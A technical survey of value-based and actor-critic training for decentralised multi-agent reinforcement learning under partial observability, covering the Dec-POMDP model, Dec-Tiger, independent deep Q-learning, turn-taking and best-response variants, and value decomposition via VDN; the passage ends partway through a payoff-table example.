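# Value-based and actor-critic training for decentralised multi-agent reinforcement learning under partial observability

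## What decentralised agents learn, and from what

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents, by trial and error, to maximise a shared reward. The agents might be robots emptying bins in an office building, routers passing packets to their neighbours, or sensors detecting intruders. Usually each agent observes only a small part of the world, and limited bandwidth or unreliable links prevent it from sharing everything it observes. It must therefore choose its actions based on what it has observed itself.

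Researchers train such teams in two main ways. Value-based methods learn to estimate the total reward that will follow each action an agent could take, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Actor-critic methods train a policy (the actor) directly and use a learned value estimate (the critic) to work out which actions did better than expected. Both face two difficulties that often occur together but have different causes. An agent's observations may leave out something it needs to know, which would be a problem even if it were alone. Its team-mates also keep changing their behaviour as they learn, and letting every agent see everything would not solve this.

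### The Dec-POMDP

The standard model of the task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *A First Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as a tuple of nine components:

- $\mathbb{I}$ is the set of $n$ agents.
- $\mathbb{S}$ is the set of states of the world. The environment draws the starting state from a distribution $b_0$.
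- $\mathbb{A}_i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$. One action from each agent makes up a joint action $\mathbf{a} = \langle a_1, \dots, a_n \rangle$.
- $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$ is the probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ moves the world from state $s$ to state $s'$.
- $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the reward, a single number for the whole team.
- $\mathbb{O}_i$ is the set of observations agent $i$ can receive, and $O(\mathbf{a}, s', \mathbf{o})$ is the probability of the joint observation $\mathbf{o}$ when $\mathbf{a}$ has led to $s'$.
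- $\mathcal{H}$ is the horizon, the number of steps, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is a discount factor that shrinks later rewards.

At each step all the agents act at once, the world changes state, and each agent receives its own component $o_i$ of the joint observation. It does not see the state or its team-mates' actions and observations. The training algorithm receives the reward, but the agents do not see it while acting. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2011) excludes the reward from what agents observe because it can carry information about the state that the observations lack.

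What an agent has to go on is its history $h_i$, the sequence of its own observations and actions so far. The joint history $\mathbf{h} = \langle h_1, \dots, h_n \rangle$ collects the histories of all the agents, and no single agent has access to it. A decentralised policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ gives the probability that agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ after history $h_i$, and the joint policy is the product $\boldsymbol{\pi}(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$. The team's objective is the expected return, the discounted sum of the shared rewards:

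$$J(\boldsymbol{\pi}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\Big]$$

The value $V^{\boldsymbol{\pi}}(\mathbf{h})$ is the return the team can expect from joint history $\mathbf{h}$ onwards if the agents follow the joint policy $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. The action value $Q^{\boldsymbol{\pi}}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$ is the expected return if they take joint action $\mathbf{a}$ at $\mathbf{h}$ and then follow $\boldsymbol{\pi}$.

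Every Dec-POMDP has an optimal joint policy that is deterministic. An agent following a deterministic policy can reconstruct its past actions from its observations, so many implementations leave actions out of the history. Leaving them out may not work for stochastic policies, which policy-gradient methods need. Reactive policies go further and use only the current observation. Amato warns that they can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory, though they do well when the problem is almost fully observable.

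### Two agents, two doors and a tiger

A small problem called Dec-Tiger shows why agents need memory. Nair, Tambe and colleagues introduced it in *Taming Decentralized POMDPs* by adding a second agent to a classic single-agent problem. Two agents stand in a corridor with two doors. One door hides a tiger and the other hides treasure, with both arrangements equally likely at the start. At every step, each agent opens the left door, opens the right door or listens. If both listen, each independently hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85 and on the wrong side with probability 0.15. If either opens a door, the environment places the tiger at random again, and each agent hears it on the left or right with equal probability, regardless of where it is. Neither agent sees what the other did, so an agent that was listening cannot tell that a reset has happened.

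| What the two agents do | Team reward |
|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the treasure door | +20 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the treasure door, the other listens | +9 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |

Suppose both agents listen once and then each opens the door away from the sound it heard. Both hear correctly with probability 0.7225, both hear wrongly with probability 0.0225, and they disagree and open different doors with probability 0.255. The expected reward for opening the doors is about −12.2, compared with −2 for listening again, and nearly all the expected penalty comes from the disagreements.

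If the agents listen twice, and each then opens a door only if it heard the same side both times and otherwise listens again, the expected reward at the third step is about +9.2. The expected total is about +5.2 after subtracting the penalties for the two rounds of listening. A reactive policy cannot express this rule. An agent that has just heard "left" should assign a probability of about 0.97 to the tiger being on the left if it also heard "left" the time before, and 0.5 if it heard "right", but its current observation is the same in both cases.

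An agent needs to predict its team-mate's action as well as remember its own observations, and that action depends on sounds that only the team-mate heard. Suppose the agent that has heard "left" twice is considering the right-hand door. Its expected reward for opening it is about +17.9 if its team-mate is certain to open the same door, about +5.7 if the team-mate is certain to listen, and −100, wherever the tiger is, if the team-mate is going to open the left door.

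What an agent can infer from its own history also depends on how its team-mate behaves. The figure of 0.97 holds only if the team-mate listened on both steps. If the team-mate had opened a door on the second step, the tiger would have moved, the second sound would have been noise, and the same two "lefts" would have left the odds even.

Nair and colleagues describe the general case, in which an agent whose team-mates' policies stay fixed faces an ordinary single-agent problem with hidden information. To solve it, the agent needs a probability distribution over its team-mates' observation histories as well as the states of the world, because those histories determine what the team-mates do next. While the team-mates are still learning, this single-agent problem keeps changing, which is known as non-stationarity.

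### Why nobody solves the problem exactly

A single agent that cannot see the state has a convenient way to compress its history. It can maintain a belief, a probability for each state, and forget the rest. A team has no such option, as Oliehoek and colleagues explain, because computing the joint belief takes everybody's actions and observations, and no agent has these while acting. Policies therefore have to be functions of whole histories, and there are a great many of them. A deterministic policy for one agent assigns an action to every observation history it might meet. Over the whole horizon the number of such histories is

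$$m = 1 + |\mathbb{O}_i| + |\mathbb{O}_i|^2 + \dots + |\mathbb{O}_i|^{\mathcal{H}-1}$$

so the agent has $|\mathbb{A}_i|^m$ policies to choose from, a number that grows doubly exponentially with the horizon. In Dec-Tiger, with three actions and two observations, three steps allow 2,187 policies for each agent and about 4.8 million joint policies. With four steps there are roughly $2 \times 10^{14}$ joint policies, and with five about $4 \times 10^{29}$.

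Better search helps only so far, because the decentralised problem provably has no polynomial-time algorithm and most likely needs doubly exponential time. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the finite-horizon problem with two or more agents is NEXP-complete, a result they first published in 2000. This means it is as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. The equivalent problem for a single agent that sees the state is P-complete, so it can be solved in polynomial time. If the single agent does not see the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and exact methods take exponential time in the worst case.

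Their proof turns a tiling puzzle into a Dec-POMDP in which each of two agents privately learns one position on a grid and has to name a tile for it. The team is penalised if the two tiles could not belong to one legal tiling. Since neither agent knows the other's position, the team can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if both policies encode the same complete, legal tiling of a grid exponentially larger than the problem's description. Bernstein and colleagues also showed that with three or more agents the problem stays NEXP-complete even when the agents' combined observations identify the state exactly, so splitting the information among the agents is enough to make the problem hard.

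Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues (2014), in *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Decentralized POMDPs*, point out that finding a solution within a fixed error of the optimum is NEXP-complete as well. Unless two complexity classes that most theorists believe are different are in fact equal, no method that runs in less than doubly exponential time can guarantee how far its answer is from the optimum. These are worst-case results, and their exact planner did much better than the worst case would suggest on many test problems. Still, neither value-based nor actor-critic learning has a general guarantee of producing a near-optimal team, so the choice between them has to rest on narrower theorems and on experiments.

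### Learning action values

Q-learning is the root of all the value-based methods considered here. In its single-agent form it keeps an estimate $Q(s, a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. For an agent in a Dec-POMDP the history takes the place of the state. After agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ at history $h_i$, the algorithm receives the reward $r$, extends the history to $h_i'$ and computes a target

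$$y_i = r + \gamma \max_{b \in \mathbb{A}_i} Q_i(h_i', b)$$

where $b$ runs over the actions the agent could take next. It then moves the old estimate a fraction $\alpha$, the learning rate, of the way towards that target:

$$Q_i(h_i, a_i) \leftarrow (1 - \alpha) \, Q_i(h_i, a_i) + \alpha \, y_i$$

The difference $y_i - Q_i(h_i, a_i)$ is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and one based on slightly more information. The trained agent acts greedily, choosing $\arg\max_{a_i} Q_i(h_i, a_i)$. During training it usually acts $\epsilon$-greedily, picking a random action with a small probability $\epsilon$ to explore.

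The target $y_i$ is bootstrapped, meaning that it contains a learned estimate. Bootstrapping lets an agent learn from each step without waiting for the episode to end, but errors in the estimates for later steps spread to those for earlier steps.

A table of values soon becomes impossibly large, and the deep Q-network (DQN) replaces it with a neural network with parameters $\theta$. Training minimises the squared temporal-difference error:

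$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\langle h, a, r, h' \rangle \sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \big( r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\theta^-}(h', a') - Q_\theta(h, a) \big)^2 \Big]$$

Two additions keep this stable. The replay buffer $\mathcal{D}$ stores past experience, and the algorithm draws training batches from it at random, so it can reuse each experience many times and successive updates do not all come from the same few moments. The target network $Q_{\theta^-}$ is an older copy of the network that the algorithm refreshes only occasionally, so the target does not shift with every update. The original DQN took the state as input. For partially observable problems, the usual remedy is to add recurrent layers, whose internal state is a learned summary of the history, and to store sequences of experience in the buffer instead of isolated steps.

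Q-learning is off-policy, which means it can learn from data generated by older or different policies. Its target uses the best next action according to the current estimates, whatever the agent did next, so old experience remains usable as long as the environment has not changed. On-policy methods learn only from data that the current policy has just generated, and discard it after a few updates.

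### Learning a policy with a critic

Policy-gradient methods represent the policy itself as a network, with parameters $\psi_i$ for agent $i$, and adjust those parameters in the direction that raises the expected return. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, runs an episode and then applies

$$\psi_i \leftarrow \psi_i + \alpha \gamma^t G \, \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$$

where $G$ is the discounted sum of the rewards actually received from step $t$ onwards. Actions that preceded a high return become more probable. There is no bootstrapping in this rule, but $G$ depends on every random event in the rest of the episode, so the updates are noisy. Subtracting a baseline, a quantity that does not depend on the chosen action, reduces the noise without changing the average update.

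An actor-critic method goes further and replaces the sampled return with a learned estimate $\hat{V}$:

$$\psi_i \leftarrow \psi_i + \alpha \gamma^t \big( r + \gamma \hat{V}(x') - \hat{V}(x) \big) \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$$

The bracketed term is again a temporal-difference error, so the critic bootstraps. If the action turns out better than the critic's estimate, the update makes that action more likely. The critic's input $x$ can be the agent's own history, all the agents' histories, the true state, or some combination, but the actor's input must be $h_i$.

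*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) notes that the critic is used only to train the actors, and the team can discard it afterwards. This is why the critic can use extra information. A value-based agent still needs its Q-function to choose actions after training, so extra information has to enter its training less directly.

### Independent or centralised training

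In independent learning, each agent learns from its own history and the shared reward, and treats its team-mates as part of the environment. Any single-agent algorithm can be used. Independent learning is the only option when agents must learn in the field with no training phase beforehand. Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) assumes such a phase, typically in a simulator, where the algorithm may use information that the agents will lack when they act, such as the true state or the other agents' policies.

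Centralised training for decentralised execution (CTDE) predates reinforcement learning. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, traces it through the planning literature to economists' work on team decisions in the 1950s, and says that to his knowledge nobody has formally defined it. As a result, it is unclear which methods count as CTDE. In many implementations, the agents share one set of network parameters, which speeds up learning. Amato counts this as a form of CTDE, whereas *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) lists parameter-sharing variants under decentralised training.

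Whether a method is value-based or actor-critic is a separate matter from whether its training is independent or centralised. *Coordination Matters* (2026), a study of how to evaluate cooperative agents, sorts its methods along both lines, and all four combinations are in use:

| | Independent learning | CTDE |
|---|---|---|
| Value-based | Independent Q-learning, with a table or a network per agent | Value decomposition: VDN, QMIX |
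| Actor-critic | Independent actor-critic, IPPO | MADDPG, COMA, MAPPO |

Value decomposition learns a joint action value built from one value function per agent, so each agent can still act using its own function. IPPO and MAPPO are multi-agent versions of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an on-policy actor-critic algorithm. IPPO, the independent version, gives each agent a critic that estimates value from its local information, while MAPPO uses a centralised critic.

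If QMIX beats IPPO, the reason may be that it learns action values or that it uses extra information in training, and the result alone is not enough to tell which. The on-policy/off-policy distinction also does not follow the rows of the table, since MADDPG is an actor-critic method that trains from a replay buffer.

### What "MADQN" means

The name MADQN (multi-agent deep Q-network) refers to different methods in different papers. *MAGNet* (2020) uses it for a scheme that trains one agent at a time while the others' policies stay fixed. Each newly trained agent then passes its policy to its allies. Training in turns removes much of the non-stationarity, but it requires a way to coordinate the turns.

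Elsewhere, the name usually means that each agent has its own Q-network and all the agents learn at once. *Learning-Based Joint User-AP Association and Resource Allocation in Ultra Dense Network* (2020), on wireless networks, trains each agent on its own utility. *Multi-vehicle Platoon Overtaking Using NoisyNet Multi-Agent Deep Q-Learning Network* (2023) gives each agent a separate reward, network and replay buffer. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing in Supply Chains* (2025), each seller's network learns from an individual reward for revenue and stable prices. These tasks are not Dec-POMDPs, because the agents don't share a single reward.

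Methods also differ in how much memory they give agents. *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends DQN to many agents by giving each a Q-function of its current observation and action, so the resulting policies are reactive and do not depend on earlier observations.

Here MADQN means one deep Q-network per agent, trained by independent learning on the shared reward, with a replay buffer and a target network. Each network takes its agent's history as input, except in experiments identified as using only the current observation.

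## The case for giving each agent its own Q-network

MADQN's main attraction is that it can run where nobody can collect the team's data in one place. *I2Q* (Jiang and Lu, 2022) gives the example of vehicles or robots that belong to different companies and may have no access to each other's actions, even during training.

Independent learning also keeps the networks small. With ten agents and five actions each, an agent's network has five outputs, while a Q-function over joint actions would have to cover about 9.8 million combinations. The replay buffer lets agents learn from past episodes more than once, which matters when episodes are hard to collect. Improvements to single-agent Q-learning, such as a better memory or a less biased target, carry over without redesign.

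The approach goes back to Ming Tan, who ran Q-learning separately for each agent in 1993. Tampuu and colleagues replaced Tan's Q-tables with deep Q-networks in 2015, for agents that could see everything. In the same year, Hausknecht and Stone added recurrent layers to a single agent's network to handle partial observability, and Foerster and colleagues combined the two ideas in 2016. *Deep Decentralized Multi-task Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Omidshafiei, Pazis and colleagues, 2017) built on this recurrent version, adding more optimistic updates and a replay buffer that keeps the agents' samples synchronised.

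### The training loop

Amato gives pseudocode for independent recurrent Q-learning. With a standard correction for overestimation added at step 5, agent $i$ runs the following loop while its team-mates run their own copies:

1. Choose a learning rate $\alpha$, an exploration rate $\epsilon$ and a copying interval $C$. Initialise the online network $Q_{\theta_i}$, copy its parameters into the target network $Q_{\theta_i^-}$, and create an empty replay buffer $\mathcal{D}_i$.
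2. At the start of an episode, clear the recurrent network's internal state, so that the history $h_i$ is empty.
3. At each step, feed the latest action and observation into the network, which updates its internal state and outputs one value per action. Take a random action with probability $\epsilon$, and otherwise the action with the highest value. Record the action $a_i$, the shared reward $r$ and the new observation $o_i$.
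4. When the episode ends, store the whole sequence in $\mathcal{D}_i$. If the buffer is full, discard the oldest episode.
5. Draw an episode, or a small batch of them, from $\mathcal{D}_i$. Clear the internal state and run the network through the episode from its first step. At each step, extend $h_i$ to $h_i' = h_i a_i o_i$ and compute the target

$$y_i = r + \gamma \, Q_{\theta_i^-}\big(h_i', \, \arg\max_{b \in \mathbb{A}_i} Q_{\theta_i}(h_i', b)\big)$$

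   or simply $y_i = r$ at the last step. Treating $y_i$ as a constant, adjust $\theta_i$ by gradient descent on the loss $\big(y_i - Q_{\theta_i}(h_i, a_i)\big)^2$.
6. Every $C$ episodes, copy $\theta_i$ into $\theta_i^-$. Go back to step 2.

The buffer holds whole episodes because the network has to rebuild its summary of the history before it can estimate the value of an action late in the episode. Many implementations save time by sampling shorter windows, such as ten steps, but the network then starts each window without any information about the earlier steps.

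The correction at step 5 is double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt proposed in 2010 and later, with Guez and Silver, adapted to deep networks. It reduces the upward bias that comes from taking the maximum of noisy estimates. If three actions are each worth 5 and the network estimates them at 4, 5 and 6, the maximum is 6, and bootstrapping spreads the excess to earlier steps. Double Q-learning chooses the action with the online network but takes its value from the target network, which is less likely to overestimate the same action. Since the target network is an old copy of the online one, their errors are correlated and some of the bias remains.

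Agents can also share parameters, so that a single network learns from all the agents' experience. The agents can still act differently because their histories differ, but two agents with identical histories would choose the same greedy action. To avoid this, implementations often add an agent identifier to the network's input. Sharing is most common when the agents have the same action and observation spaces. Sharing requires a central place to pool data or parameters, so it can't be used when agents cannot communicate during training.

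### One update, worked through

Suppose two agents are learning Dec-Tiger with episodes of three steps and $\gamma = 0.9$. One agent has heard "left" once. It listens again, hears "left" a second time, and the team receives −2 because both agents listened. The current estimate for listening at the earlier history is 1.5. At the new history, partway through training, the two networks give these values:

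| Next action | Online network | Target network |
|---|---|---|
| Open the left door | −60 | −55 |
| Open the right door | 8 | 5 |
| Listen | 4 | 6 |

The online network's highest estimate is for the right door, and the target network's estimate for that action is 5. The target is $-2 + 0.9 \times 5 = 2.5$, and the temporal-difference error is $2.5 - 1.5 = 1$. In a table with a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for listening would rise from 1.5 to 1.6. In a network, the gradient step moves the estimate in the same direction but also changes the values of other histories, because they share parameters.

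Without the double-Q correction, the algorithm would have used the target network's maximum, 6, which would have given a target of 3.4 and an error of 1.9.

### What the Q-value averages over

The agent's network takes only its own history and action as input, but the reward also depends on the hidden state and on what the team-mates do. The learned value has to average over both. Writing $\mathbf{h}_{-i}$ and $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ for the team-mates' histories and actions, and expanding a formula that Amato gives, the value that independent Q-learning aims at is

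$$Q_i(h_i, a_i) = \sum_{s, \mathbf{h}_{-i}, \mathbf{a}_{-i}} P(s, \mathbf{h}_{-i} \mid h_i) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid h_j) \Big( R(s, \mathbf{a}) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{o_i}\big[\max_{b} Q_i(h_i', b)\big] \Big)$$

This average depends on the team-mates' policies in two ways. The policies give the probabilities $\pi_j$ of the team-mates' current actions, and they also affect $P(s, \mathbf{h}_{-i} \mid h_i)$, which describes what the agent can infer from its own history.

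Dec-Tiger shows how far the average can move. Suppose both agents have listened twice, one of them has heard "left" both times, and it is the last step. The expected reward for opening the right-hand door depends on how the team-mate chooses its own final action:

| Team-mate's rule at the last step | Expected reward for opening the right door |
|---|---|
| Choose one of the three actions at random | −25.5 |
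| Open the door away from the latest sound | −0.9 |
| Open a door only after hearing the same side twice, otherwise listen | +11.1 |

The tiger, the doors and the agent's hearing are the same in all three cases. An estimate of −25.5 would be right for a team-mate that was still exploring, but about 37 too low once the team-mate had learned the third rule. The error would also spread to earlier steps, because the value of listening at the second step depends on the value of the best action at the third step.

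The average changes because the team-mate is learning, not because information is hidden. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Games* (2021) explains that, even when agents observe the state, an agent's Q-learning converges with probability 1 if the others keep their policies fixed, but this guarantee no longer holds when they all learn.

Amato notes that nobody knows in general which assumptions make independent Q-learning converge, or to what, but that it can perform well. So Omidshafiei and colleagues make too strong a prediction when they conclude that multi-agent versions of algorithms that assume a stationary environment are "inevitably ill-fated".

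### Discrete actions and greedy choices

MADQN needs a short list of actions, because its network outputs a value for each one and the agent compares them all. A robot arm that can apply any torque within a range has no such list, and finding the best torque would mean solving an optimisation problem at every step. The usual remedy is to train a second network to output the action with the highest Q-value, which makes the method a form of actor-critic learning.

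The trained policy is also deterministic, apart from any exploration left switched on. In principle, this doesn't lower the achievable return if each agent uses its full history, since every Dec-POMDP has an optimal deterministic joint policy. It can lower the return if the network's memory merges histories that call for different actions. Greedy choice can also make non-stationarity worse during training. If two actions are valued at 5.0 and 5.1, a small update can reverse their order. The agent then switches from almost always taking one action at that history to almost always taking the other, which abruptly changes the environment for its team-mates.

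### Taking turns to learn

If only one agent learns at a time, its learning problem is stationary because the other agents' policies stay fixed. In *MA2QL* (2022), Su, Zhou and colleagues have all the agents act but let only one update its Q-function during each turn. Because the agents share a reward, any improvement for the one learning also benefits the team. The process ends in a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy that no agent can improve by changing its own policy alone, but this may not be the best joint policy. For example, if two agents earn 10 when both turn left, 5 when both turn right and nothing otherwise, both turning right is an equilibrium.

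Su and colleagues compared MA2QL with independent Q-learning on a randomly generated game with 30 states, three agents and five actions per agent, giving both methods the same number of samples and updates. MA2QL converged in fewer than 100 steps, while independent Q-learning took about 2,000 and converged to a lower return. They also tested deep versions on three battles from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a partially observable benchmark in which each agent controls one unit. Both methods reached a 100% win rate on the easy battle, and MA2QL did better on the two harder ones. On two of the three simpler particle-world tasks, independent learning was faster at first, but MA2QL performed better by the end.

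The results suggest that simultaneous learning does harm, though independent Q-learning still converged in the random game, despite having no guarantee of doing so. However, *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a similar turn-taking scheme for agents and a mediator, and found that they usually reached similar solutions when they all learned at once. Amato does not count turn-taking as fully decentralised training because it requires coordinating the turns.

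Arslan and Yüksel's algorithm, described in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Games*, removes the need for agents to take turns. All the agents keep their policies fixed for long phases while they learn values, and the joint policy eventually converges to an equilibrium. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) instead presents an algorithm designed to find the team's best policy. It is based on an idealised process in which agents occasionally experiment with new policies. If they experiment rarely enough, the probability that they choose a team-optimal policy in the long run can be made as close to 1 as desired. The practical algorithm approximates this process with independent learners that observe the global state.

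### Learning as if team-mates did their best

Jiang and Lu designed I2Q to estimate an action's value if the team-mates responded to it in the best possible way, regardless of what they currently do. This target, $\max_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}} Q(s, a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i})$, does not change as the team-mates learn.

The agent cannot see its team-mates' actions, but it can see which states follow. It first learns the value of moving from one state to another,

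$$Q_i^{ss}(s, s') = r + \gamma \max_{s''} Q_i^{ss}(s', s'')$$

where $s''$ ranges over the states that can follow $s'$. If the environment is deterministic, old data remains valid for this purpose, because the value of a move does not depend on which policies produced it. The agent then trains a model $f_i(s, a_i)$ to predict the most valuable state that could follow its action, by maximising

$$\lambda \, Q_i^{ss}\big(s, f_i(s, a_i)\big) - \big(f_i(s, a_i) - s'\big)^2$$

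The squared term keeps the predictions close to next states $s'$ that have occurred. The agent then does ordinary Q-learning with the predicted next state in place of the stored one. On sets of 100 random two-agent games, I2Q did better than independent Q-learning, which failed to reach the optimal policies.

I2Q's weakness is in handling chance events. If an action leads to a very good state once in a hundred tries through luck alone, an agent may value it as though its team-mates could reach that state every time. Jiang and Lu bound this error, which shrinks as the predicted state becomes more likely. But the survey *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still lists as an open question how to obtain the ideal transition probabilities in stochastic environments.

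The same two researchers took another route to the same target. In *Best Possible Q-Learning* (2023), Jiang and Lu have each agent keep separate batches of experience, each collected while the team-mates' policies were fixed. The agent estimates an action's expected value within one batch, which averages out the environment's randomness, and raises its stored estimate only if the new one is higher:

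$$Q_i(s, a_i) \leftarrow \max\big(Q_i(s, a_i), \, Q_i^{e}(s, a_i)\big)$$

Here $Q_i^e$ is the estimate from the chosen batch. If the values start at the lowest possible return, they rise to the optimum as long as the batches eventually cover every way the team-mates could behave, so variety in the team-mates' behaviour helps the method. However, full coverage ideally takes one batch for each joint action, or about 9.8 million batches for ten agents with five actions each. The neural version uses one mixed buffer instead. It also sometimes lowers its estimates, because always taking the maximum would accumulate positive noise. With these changes, the tabular theorem no longer applies.

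Xu, Bi and Chang (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Player Q-Learning in Episodic Markov Decision Processes with Information Asymmetry*, showed that agents can coordinate without seeing each other's actions if they all make the same calculation. In their mQ-learning algorithm, each agent keeps a table of values for joint actions. All the agents start with the same table, observe the same states and rewards, and use the same rule to break ties, so their tables stay identical and each agent can work out what the others have done. Their regret, the total return lost during training compared with the optimal policy, is at most of order

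$$\sqrt{\mathcal{H}^4 \, |\mathbb{S}| \, |\mathbb{A}| \, K}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $K$ is the number of steps of training and $|\mathbb{A}|$ is the number of joint actions. The average loss per episode falls towards zero, at the same rate as for a central controller. But $|\mathbb{A}|$ grows exponentially with the number of agents, and the agents have given up the small individual tables that made independent learning attractive.

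The proofs for all four methods assume that every agent sees the true state. Their other conditions differ:

| Method | Other main conditions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| MA2QL | One best action per agent in every state; near-complete learning in each turn; fresh data | A Nash equilibrium |
| I2Q | Deterministic environment; one optimal joint policy | The optimal joint policy |
| Best possible Q-learning | Full coverage of team-mates' possible behaviour; one optimal joint policy | The optimal joint policy |
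| mQ-learning | Shared rewards; identical starting values and tie-breaking | Average loss per episode tends to zero |

The requirement of a single best policy is the easiest to relax. If turning left together and turning right together are equally good, each agent's own values for the two actions are tied, so the agents may turn in different directions. Adding a small random reward that is the same for all agents usually breaks the tie, and the resulting loss in return is small and controllable.

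### When agents cannot see the state

Amato wrote in December 2024 that no multi-agent reinforcement learning algorithm was known to be guaranteed to converge to a global optimum. The theorems for I2Q and best possible Q-learning are exceptions for agents that see the state, but they do not apply to Dec-POMDPs. I2Q, for example, relies on all the agents learning the same values for the same state transitions, which they cannot do if each sees something different.

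Pritz and Leung (2025), in *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, propose Belief-I2Q, which first trains a model to infer the state from an agent's history. This phase needs the true state as a label, and the agents act at random during it. Each agent then learns its Q-function using its current observation and the model's output, without access to the state. The combined method has no convergence proof.

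Belief-I2Q ended with higher returns than recurrent versions of I2Q and hysteretic Q-learning (an optimistic variant of independent Q-learning) on three of four grid-world tasks, averaged over three training runs. In at least two of those three tasks, however, the agents all received the same observation, so they all lacked the same information. In the fourth task, two of ten agents knew which fields carried the higher reward, and the other eight could find out only by watching them move. All three methods did poorly on it. Pritz and Leung point out that the belief model had learned from random movements, which revealed nothing about the reward. A belief model trained before the agents learn can therefore miss information that their later behaviour would reveal.

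*Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives a proof for agents with private observations, under stronger assumptions about the task. The agents must share a reward, or have rewards that are aligned in a similar way, and their actions must not affect each other's states or observations. The proof also assumes that when two histories lead an agent to different beliefs about the state, each further action and observation shrinks the difference by at least a fixed proportion. A window of recent observations and actions is then nearly as good as the full history.

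Under these and some further conditions, independent learners reach an approximate Nash equilibrium, and the amount of data they need does not grow exponentially with the number of agents. The algorithm estimates a model of the task and improves the policies gradually, so the result does not cover MADQN. It also would not cover Dec-Tiger, where one agent can move the tiger for both agents by opening a door.

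## The case for splitting a joint Q-value among the agents

Suppose one robot delivers a parcel while another, out of its sight, turns a corner. Both receive the same reward of +5. If each robot trains by MADQN, the second robot's network will raise its estimate for turning the corner, although the turn had nothing to do with the delivery. Working out whose actions earned a shared reward is called the credit assignment problem. Value-based methods address it with value decomposition, which builds one joint value from the agents' separate Q-functions.

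A single Q-function over joint actions would also account for every agent's action, but an agent that sees only its own history could not use it to choose an action. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, found another difficulty, which they call the lazy agent problem. Once one agent learns something useful, the second agent's exploration interferes with it and lowers the team's reward, so the second agent learns to do nothing.

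### The individual-global-max condition

Splitting the joint value is only useful if the agents' separate choices add up to a good joint choice. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, named the requirement individual-global-max, or IGM. Individual functions $Q_i$ satisfy it for a joint value $Q_{tot}$ at joint history $\mathbf{h}$ if

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \Big\langle \arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(h_1, a_1), \; \dots, \; \arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(h_n, a_n) \Big\rangle$$

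In other words, if every agent takes the action its own function ranks highest, the team takes the joint action with the highest joint value. This also reduces the computation needed for training, because the algorithm can find the maximum for its target by maximising each agent's function separately instead of searching through the joint actions.

The condition constrains only which action ranks highest. An individual $Q_i$ need not estimate any expected return, so Amato calls it a utility rather than a value function.

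### VDN adds the values

Sunehag and colleagues' value decomposition network (VDN) uses the simplest combination that satisfies IGM, which is a sum:

$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i} Q_i(h_i, a_i)$$

The training loop follows MADQN's, except that one buffer holds all the agents' experience together and the agents share a single loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\Big(r + \gamma \sum_i \max_{b} Q_i^{\theta^-}(h_i', b) - \sum_i Q_i^{\theta}(h_i, a_i)\Big)^2\Big]$$

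The temporal-difference error passes back through the sum into every agent's network. In the parcel example, both networks may at first raise their estimates. Over many episodes, though, only the delivering robot's history predicts the reward. Once that robot's network has learned to predict the +5, the sum already includes it, and no error remains to change the other robot's network.

Sunehag and colleagues observed this in Fetch, a game where two agents with a very small field of view collect items for 3 points and drop them off for 5. Each agent's component of the joint value mostly rose before its own pick-ups and drop-offs, although the algorithm never received separate rewards.

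The experiments compared nine architectures on seven two-player maze tasks, with ten training runs each. The decomposed agents did much better than both independent and centralised learners. On the hardest version of Fetch, however, one of the decomposed agents was still lazy when the two had separate weights, and sharing weights helped. In another task, where one agent's rewards were ten times the other's, sharing weights caused problems.

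### Tables that a sum can and cannot fit

Consider a one-step game in which each of two agents chooses A or B. A sum fits the following rewards exactly:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 0 | 2 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 3 | 5 |

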